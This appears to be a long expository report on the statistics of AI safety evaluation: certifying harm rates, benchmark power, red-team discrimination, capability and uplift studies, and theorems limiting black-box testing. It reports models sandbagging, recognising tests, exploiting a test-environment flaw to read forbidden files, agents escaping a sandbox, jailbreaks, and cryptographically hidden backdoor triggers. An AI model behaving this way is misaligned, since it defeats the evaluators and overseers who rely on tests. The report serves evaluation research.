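A certifier who fixes the number of requests beforehand may send more than necessary. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose checking the evidence as it comes in. They define lacking an ability as having a success rate below a stated threshold, and test for that statistically. Their procedure gives the same guarantees as a fixed-length test, and when the ability really is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

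The procedure builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every trial. For the assistant with possible rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, each clean answer lowers the ratio by about 0.05%, and each harmful answer doubles it, undoing about 1,385 clean ones. The certifier stops when the ratio reaches either a lower limit, which passes the assistant, or an upper limit, which fails it. The certifier must choose both limits before starting, because someone who watches the results and stops when they look good will issue false certificates more often than the stated rate.

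The saving is an average, so an unlucky run can still be long. Testing for the rarest harms would also remain impractical, because cutting 300,000 requests by 40% still leaves 180,000.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many abilities at once. Suppose the certifier issues a separate certificate for each of the 12 chemicals, with a 5% chance of error on each. If the assistant were at the limit for all 12, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 12, which raises the requirement from 2,995 clean requests per chemical to 5,478. A single certificate that requires a pass on every chemical doesn't need this correction, because an assistant over the limit on even one has at most a 5% chance of passing that part. But the certifier would still need 2,995 requests per chemical, or almost 36,000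 in total. The claim in the running example takes fewer requests to test because it limits only the overall rate across the 12, so the assistant could be over the limit on one chemical and still deserve its certificate.

When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked an ability were underpowered, because the evaluators had run too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This can easily happen when each trial is expensive. Even 20 failures in 20 attempts at a long task rule out only success rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

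### Comparing systems takes more trials than certifying one

Developers often want to show that a new version is safer than the last one. Whether a test is likely to show this depends on its power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if there is one. Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, and none reached the usual target of 80%.

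| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each version. Certifying a single model takes fewer. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Comparing two versions is harder because both produce a few failures, and chance can easily account for the difference between five and three. Kaur's calculation therefore supports using some existing suites to certify a single model against a fairly common harm, but not to rank models. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, none of the eight suites is long enough for either purpose. An unsafe model with that rate would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73.1%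 of the time.

Kaur did not run any models for this audit. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, and only the number of prompts differed. Kaur calls these rates "defensible rather than authoritative", since developers publish few estimates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Even with many more questions, a perfect score on either would be very little evidence about whether the chat assistant gives out recipes for toxic chemicals.

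### When the trials are not independent

Test writers often make a large benchmark by rewording a smaller number of templates. If the assistant refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds less evidence than the first. In the extreme case, where all versions of a template always get the same result, 3,000 requests from 120 templates provide as much evidence as 120 independent trials. An assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then have an 89% chance of a clean result, not the 5% a certifier would calculate by treating all 3,000 requests as independent.

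Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of versions per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 versions per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the certifier's 3,000 requests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. With 10 versions per template, the design effect is 1.9.

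Putting 880 into the formula for a clean result gives a false certification rate of about 41%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own harm rate. Under that model, the false certification rate for the same 3,000 requests is about 23%. The shortcut overstates the rate in this case, but 23% is still more than four times the 5% the certifier intended. To get back to 5% under the beta-binomial model, the certifier would need about 243 templates instead of 120. Writing new templates is therefore a better use of effort than adding versions of old ones.

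Asking the same question several times causes a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the risk to users depends on the share of responses that are harmful. If one such response was enough to flag a prompt, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been more harmful than a refusal. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine reported how strongly the results were correlated.

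### Checking that the test can find anything

A harm rate depends on both the model and how the tester looks for harm. A skilled red-teamer may get a recipe out of an assistant that refused 3,000 plain requests. Kaur therefore extends the likelihood ratio to red-teaming by asking how often a given procedure would succeed against an unsafe system and how often against a safe one.

Suppose a red team gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, which divides the odds that the assistant is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose another team succeeds against 90% of unsafe assistants and 85% of safe ones, perhaps because its scoring rule counts ordinary chemistry as harmful. A failed campaign by this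 team has a ratio of only 0.67, so five of them provide less evidence than one by the first team.

Both teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe systems, the figure red-teamers usually report. Discrimination, the gap between a procedure's success rates against unsafe and safe systems, makes a failed attack informative. Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the mathematics, and they don't describe any real red team.

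In this calculation, one trial is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has completed one trial, because the messages depend on one another. A second trial starts from scratch, with a different expert or a new random seed and nothing carried over. A developer who counted each message separately could report 100 trials instead of one.

To find out how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe systems, the tester needs a positive control, a reference system known to have the dangerous ability. For the chat assistant, this could be a version without the safety training or the output filter, once the chemists have confirmed that it gives usable recipes. If the red team can't get a recipe from that version, its failure to get one from the real assistant is not evidence that the assistant is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such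 reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

A few successes against the control leave the red team's true success rate uncertain. If the team succeeds in 10 campaigns out of 10, the true rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. With that lower figure and the same 10% success rate against safe assistants, one failed campaign against the real assistant lowers the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of about 3.5 instead of nine. The success rate against safe systems is harder to measure, because the tester first needs systems that are known to be safe, so Kaur suggests using a cautious upper estimate. Results from the control can also be misleading if the real assistant recognises the test and behaves better than usual, because the procedure will then be less effective against the assistant than against the control.

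A positive control is just as useful for a fixed benchmark, because it can expose a broken grader. Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability at City University London, observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever decides if an output is correct, then matter more than the number of trials. For instance, if the grader misses half of the usable recipes, the certifier needs 5,990 clean requests instead of 2,995. If there is a 5% chance that the grader misses all of them, no number of clean requests will bring the chance of false certification below 5%. Mixing some known recipes in with the assistant's answers would reveal either fault.

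### Counting trials in real use

Engineers have applied the same arithmetic to software and vehicles in service, counting hours or miles instead of prompts. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the requirement that an airliner's critical systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

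Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. To have a 50% chance of a billion more clean hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion, which would take about 114,000 years with a single system.

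An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who is willing to test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure. That person essentially has to believe this before testing starts. A developer's good record helps only a little. If all 10 earlier products met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12.

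Fixing a fault can also make earlier test results less useful, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the software for a long time again seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair. The same applies if the chat assistant fails on its 2,000th request and the company retrains it, because the 1,999 clean answers came from the model before retraining.

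Driverless cars are the best-documented case of an AI system being used enough to answer some of these questions. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show at 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

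Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety against fatal crashes by test-driving before release. They were much more hopeful about common harms such as reported injuries. These occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show safety against them.

Ten years later, the evidence fits that forecast well. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. That gap is too large to be chance. If the human figure is right, 3 crashes rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate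 above about 13% of the human one.

These are Waymo's own calculations, but they use crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller advantage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and puts Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% below that of human drivers.

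The evidence on deaths is much weaker, even though Waymo has driven almost the required 275 million miles. That requirement assumes no deaths, and Waymo's headline results combine deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* applies the rule of three in the same way and estimates that a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to show an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes. Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) makes the sceptical case. Its view still seems right about deaths, but it is hard to defend about injuries on the roads where Waymo has driven most.

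Those roads are a limited sample. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its main cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Adding up miles also assumes that the system stays the same. Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), defends RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is miles without accidents, and notes that the calculation treats both the car and the way people use it as unchanging. Waymo's fleet does change. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was starting to drive a new type of vehicle and preparing to expand to four more cities. It therefore makes a separate safety case before releasing a new version, rather than relying on past mileage alone.

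The company behind the chat assistant could collect similar evidence by having chemists score the assistant's answers to a random sample of real requests from the public. That would remove the worry that the test requests are unrealistic, but the company could do it only once the assistant was in use. If the company replaced version 4.1 with version 4.2 halfway through, the certifier would also need a reason to believe that the old version's clean answers were still evidence about the new one.

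## Testing for dangerous abilities and proving a negative

The chat assistant's certificate sets an upper limit on how often the assistant gives out usable instructions. A threat assessor also needs to know what the underlying model could tell someone who got past the assistant's refusals and filter. To find out, testers try to get the model to do the dangerous task or a safe stand-in for it. Success shows that the model has the ability, but if it fails, the testers still have to find out why.

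### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model's success on a test establishes what Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound, because the model can do at least that much. Security measures then have to handle at least that level of ability. It is less clear how far the result applies to other settings. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions of the same kind. But attackers don't take their tasks from a question set, and the model may do much better when they use it.

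Failed tests don't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because a model that has an ability can still fail a test for it.

Often the testers have done too little to bring the ability out. This effort, called elicitation, includes wording prompts well, building supporting software and training the model further. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With better supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

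Testers may also withhold tools that real users would have, or allow too few attempts. A model that succeeds on one try in ten will usually fail a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives the example of Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability. The company first reported a score of about 0.15 with one attempt per task, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72.

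Finally, the model may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognised a hacking test could do badly on it, and its developer might then settle for weaker security. Some researchers propose training the model further on correct answers to make it show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people already have the answers, as with known software flaws, but there are no examples to train on for flaws that no human has discovered.

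When a model narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task, it is hard to tell whether the model is safe, because it might pick up what it lacks from material that a user pastes into the conversation.

### The steps of a dangerous-ability evaluation

A careful evaluation has a threat model, tasks, elicitation, a human baseline, a threshold set in advance and a safety margin. Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a biology evaluation with most of these elements.

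The threat model describes who might do what with the model's help. Anthropic uses two. CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help them. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

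The tasks stand in for steps in the threat. For CB-1, Anthropic used two long exercises in planning how to acquire a pathogen, a set of virology questions with images, and a test of whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. For CB-2, it used two problems from Dyno Therapeutics, on RNA sequences and on the protein shells of harmless viruses. Dyno had not published the data, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

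To draw out more of Mythos 5.1's abilities, Anthropic ran some of the tests on a "helpful-only" version with its safety training removed. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. On the RNA problem, the final version of the model had eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). Those limits kept it from showing everything it could do. The model did better on every measure when Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied reports on eight attempts by an earlier model.

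A human baseline gives the scores meaning. Since 2018, Dyno has given the RNA problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, with instructions to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Anthropic then compared the model's results with thresholds for what it calls notable capability:

| Test | Threshold | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two pathogen-planning exercises | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
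| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens by at least one method | Met for 1 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design | Better than 75% of the human participants | Exceeded on both |
| Viral shell prediction | Better than a standard protein model | Exceeded |

The safety margin is the distance between the result that triggers precautions and the level at which the model would be dangerous. It has to cover whatever ability the testers failed to bring out, and nobody knows how much that is. A margin that allowed for double the measured score would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2. Anthropic provides a margin through its precautions instead of a number. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, although it isn't sure of this, and restricts the model's use in some biological research, although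 it judges that the model falls short of CB-2.

The CB-2 judgement relied mainly on people who had worked with the model. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it produced overoptimistic plans, made mistakes only an expert would catch, and rarely produced new ideas.

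Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with a plant disease specialist, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic still concluded that specialists had a modest edge. That seems reasonable, but five teams are too few to show how large the edge is.

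### Measuring what people can do with a model

Uplift studies usually compare people working with and without a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing the model alone, to show whether the people added anything. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

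The 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cited as finding no significant effect was an uplift study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The companies' safety classifiers were off, and the judges did not know which group each participant was in.

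Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models seriously reducing people's chances or more than doubling them. But participants with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval that again included 1 (no uplift).

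Vaccaro and colleagues object to reporting such results as "no significant difference". They recommend testing whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter, which is called an equivalence test. Their example is a fivefold uplift, which Hong and colleagues' interval rules out. If a doubling would matter, the trial was too small, because an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a baseline of 6.6% would have required about 250 people in each group.

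*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift on work done at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, interprets the two studies as a sign that models may help more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This seems consistent with the laboratory trial, in which both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

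Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the most out of the models. An uplift study's result therefore depends on the participants' skill at elicitation as well as the model's ability, and people with more practice might do better.

These studies are still uncommon and slow to run. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial by Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people per group, and none by six other leading companies. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and far more capable models have come out since. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to forecast the uplift from new models, with human trials as spot checks. That would save time, but the forecasts would depend on the relationship between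 scores and uplift staying the same.

### What evaluations can and cannot do

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities and, with enough effort, assess some of the risk that people will misuse an existing model. Evaluators have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, because attackers can then retrain the model. An assessor who relies on those advantages therefore also needs evidence about the developer's security.

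The attacker's incentives matter too. A government with its own weapons scientists may have little reason to spend money eliciting abilities from a model that is no better than those scientists. If the model could do something new or save a lot of labour, the same government might put more effort into elicitation than the evaluators did.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot do the following, even with more thorough testing:

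- **Set upper bounds.** Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything a model can do.
- **Forecast the abilities of future models.** Precursor abilities may give no warning, because a single cause, such as a better training method, could produce them and the dangerous abilities at once.
- **Assess the risks from systems acting on their own.** Besides using abilities that its testers failed to elicit, such a system could do harm during training or internal use, before the final tests.

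They add that evaluators may not think of a danger they should test for. A language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human has considered, so nobody would have written a test for it.

Their claim about upper bounds is convincing if the bound has to hold for every possible way of using the model, but a more limited bound is possible. Hong and colleagues' trial gives fairly good evidence that novices with mid-2025 models and eight weeks in a laboratory did not become five times as likely to finish the work. That negative result is useful because the trial specified the people, the tools and the effort. It would not help in assessing a model that acts alone, because nobody can say in advance how much effort or skill the model would apply.

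### Whether companies' reports support their claims

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that companies published test results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI itself described the fourth as close to saturation, the point at which models score too well for a test to distinguish them. The company still judged that o3 fell short of its danger threshold, but didn't explain how it reached that judgment or what result would have changed it. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on.

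Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies' elicitation was poor. On part of a benchmark for AI research, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one of its models and 0.24 for that model's successor, but METR had already got the older model to score 0.51. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older model was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

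Anthropic's 2026 system card answers much of this for biology. It gives thresholds, human scores, computing budgets and the number of attempts for its main tests, and lists the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2. It also acknowledges that these weaknesses were probably somewhat worse in the helpful-only version the red-teamers used, and that this modestly reduces Anthropic's confidence.

The card is less clear about what would have changed the decision. The model passed most of the numerical thresholds, and the decision then depended on qualities such as strategic judgement, for which Anthropic set no pass mark. The same problem came up with the next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model,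 but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have put it over that threshold. Stein-Perlman had asked companies the same thing a year earlier. It is hard to see how an outsider could check the decision without an answer.

### When models pass the tests

Most of these reports have relied on an argument from inability, that a model is safe to release because it can't do anything sufficiently dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that such arguments would fail within a year.

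For known biological weapons, that forecast was about right. In 2025, several companies could no longer rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices, and Anthropic now treats its most capable models as able to do so. The argument from inability still applies to CB-2, but automated tests support it less than they once did. Anthropic has stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have beaten the best human scores. It now considers instead whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers and whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress.

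Developers now rely on safeguards for much of the protection that once came from models' lack of dangerous abilities. Mythos and Fable are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that these allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. An assessor therefore has to test whether the safeguards hold. In control evaluations, for example, red-teamers devise ways a hostile model might defeat the safeguards.

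This evidence also depends on failing to find something. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. As when a model fails an ability test, that could mean that there isn't one or that the testers missed it. There is some reason to worry that they missed it, because in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used 2025 models with their safeguards on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

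### What the theorems on finite testing prove

Several recent papers examine whether any finite set of tests could prove a claim of this kind. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski treat evaluation as inferring a model's performance on a whole family of tasks from a subset of them. They show when this is possible for a group of related environments, such as several websites that use the same chat assistant. The number of tests needed depends on how far the environments lie from a common centre, measured by a statistic called the χ²-radius.

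For example, suppose 90% of the requests on one website are in English and 10% in French, and the proportions are reversed on another. A certifier could test an even mix of the two languages and reweight the results for each site. The χ² distance from this mix is 0.64 for either site, so 1,000 requests from the mix provide roughly as much evidence as 610 (1,000 ÷ 1.64) from that site alone. If a third site received requests in Thai, which the mix doesn't contain, no number of English and French requests would be enough to certify the system for that site. Wu and colleagues' result similarly requires the environments to overlap.

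Black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, provably cannot certify in general that the model obeys a rule on every input. This is true even if the model is a Boolean circuit of limited size, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit that takes a string of 100 bits (ones and zeros) and misbehaves on exactly one string needs fewer than 200 gates, but a tester who can't look inside would have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰, to be sure of catching it. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, so a secret trigger phrase in a language model could be just as hard to find.

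*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the difficulty through the logical form of the claim. The claim that a program is unsafe is what logicians call Σ1, and one working exploit proves it. The claim that a program is safe is Π1. It means that no possible input is an exploit, so no finite list of passed tests proves it.

Kang and Kim then ask whether a very good AI model could get round this by suggesting which attacks to try. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim use this to show that any procedure that stops after a limited number of attacks will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the suggestions are. They apply the argument to OpenAI's test environment, which the company had tested and validated before its agents escaped in July 2026 by combining vulnerabilities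 that nobody knew about.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper follows a rulebook that allows approval only on evidence a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden only if it finds one. This program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when Pérez-Acle wrote.

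A gatekeeper who watches that program long enough will at least catch any violation. Confidentiality is harder to check. It requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret, and the gatekeeper can't reliably confirm even a violation. The outputs produced with two different secrets may agree for years and then differ, and an output that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow. Limiting how long programs may run makes every rule checkable in principle, but for some programs the check takes almost as long as the limit.

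### What the theorems leave open for a single system

All three impossibility results are about methods that have to work for every member of a large class, so it may still be possible to know whether one particular program is safe. For example, a short program that adds two numbers and stops provably can't send an email. Kang and Kim accept that testing can settle whether a program is safe when there is a known limit on how far the search has to go, and that a proof can settle it in other cases. Pérez-Acle found in simulations with 2.2 million random programs that the difficulty comes from adversarial cases rather than typical ones, but makes no claim about how likely deployed AI agents are to fail.

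This reply works well for the chat assistant's certificate, which allows some failures and doesn't cover every possible input. A large and representative enough sample can therefore support the certificate, regardless of the theorems about the worst case.

The reply is weaker against an attacker who searches for the worst case. Random programs are also a poor guide to a trained model that someone has tampered with or that hides what it can do. Because a real assistant accepts only inputs of limited length, testing them all is possible in theory, but there are far too many to test in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

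Pérez-Acle suggests approving less. A gatekeeper can sometimes use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, but leaves out harmless programs that are too hard to judge. A developer could restrict an AI agent to a few approved actions and try to prove that the surrounding software enforces the restriction. The proof would have to cover the software that actually runs, because an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files that were meant to be out of reach. The proof would also have to address the right property. Even if the chat assistant's company proved that a filter blocks every answer containing the names of the 12 chemicals, the assistant could still give somebody a recipe that doesn't name any of them.

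## Checking that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Suppose the chat assistant gets through all 2,995 test requests without giving a usable recipe, and the certifier issues the certificate. The assistant could still behave worse between March and August than it did in the test. The public may send kinds of request that the test left out. The website may run the model with tools, memory or instructions that the tested copy lacked. Or the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. An assessor can look for new kinds of request in the logs, compare the tested set-up with the product's, and look for signs that the model can tell a test from real use.

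### Requests that the test left out

Before release, the logs of an earlier version or a similar product are usually the best guide to what the public will ask. The assessor can sort the logs and the test requests by language, length, tone and place in the conversation, then look for groups common in the logs but rare in the test. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends listing the topics, failure modes and levels of difficulty first, then choosing test cases from each. It also recommends checking invented test cases against real user logs and breaking the results down by category.

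Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be without this kind of check. Srivastava considers a model whose behaviour depends on a trigger, a condition that is rare in tests and common in use. For example, a self-driving car's test data may contain very little snow, but an owner in a snowy region will drive through it on nearly every trip. The calculation uses four quantities:

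- ε is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger.
- δ is the share of real requests that contain it.
- L is the difference the trigger makes to the average harm per request, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of prompts the tester draws at random from the test set.

The tester wants to estimate the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that

average error ≥ (δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

In words, the average error is at least a quarter of the extra harm that the trigger causes in use, multiplied by the chance that the trigger never appears in the test. This holds for any method of estimation if the tester has to allow for both a safe model and an unsafe one that behaves identically until the trigger appears. If it never appears in the test, the two models give the same answers, so the tester must estimate the same harm for both. Their true harm differs by at least δL, so the estimate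 must be wrong by at least δL/2 for at least one of them.

If 1 in 10,000 test prompts contains the trigger and the tester runs 1,000 prompts, there is a 90.5% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the 1,000 contains it. The average error is then at least 0.226 × δL.

Suppose the chat assistant's trigger is a long, friendly conversation about chemistry homework before the request. The assistant always gives a usable recipe after such a conversation and never gives one otherwise, so L is 1. If 1 in 50 real requests follows such a conversation, the assistant's true harm rate is 2%, which is 20 times the certificate's limit of 0.1%.

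| Test prompts | Chance of never meeting the trigger | Minimum average error | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.226 × δL | 0.45 percentage points |
| 2,995 | 74.1% | 0.185 × δL | 0.37 points |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.092 × δL | 0.18 points |
| 29,956 | 5.0% | 0.013 × δL | 0.03 points |

This assistant would therefore have about a 75% chance of passing the certifier's test of 2,995 requests. Testing ten times as many requests of the same kind would reduce that chance to 5%. A single well-chosen conversation about homework would reduce it as much, if someone thought to include it.

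### Testers who adapt, and testers who can look inside

Srivastava has a separate result for testers who, like red-teamers, choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers instead of drawing prompts at random. Srivastava assumes that the trigger is scattered over the possible inputs with no pattern, so every prompt has the same chance ε of hitting it, however the tester chooses. The average error is then at least (εL ÷ 4) × (1 − mε). With the same numbers, this lower bound is 0.00225 percentage points, far below the certificate's limit.

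The bound is so small because a trigger without any pattern is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that can be common in use but still hidden from testers. Somebody with a secret key could put the trigger into every real request, while a tester with realistic computing power and no key would practically never hit it. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the tester can run the model's trigger check separately. The construction is a better description of a deliberately planted back door than of an accident of training.

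Srivastava acknowledges that the bound for adaptive testers covers only their average error, and that a guarantee about how often they go wrong is still an open problem. All the bounds concern worst-case models, so they don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. The result for random testing is still more worrying for a certifier, because the test set can differ from the public's requests even if nobody hides anything.

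A white-box tester can also use a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the trigger is present. Suppose the probe flags 90% of requests that contain the trigger and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 2% of real requests contain the trigger, the probe will flag 11.6% of all requests. The assessor can recover the 2% by subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate from 11.6% and dividing the result by 0.8, which is Srivastava's measure of the probe's quality (0.9 + 0.9 − 1).

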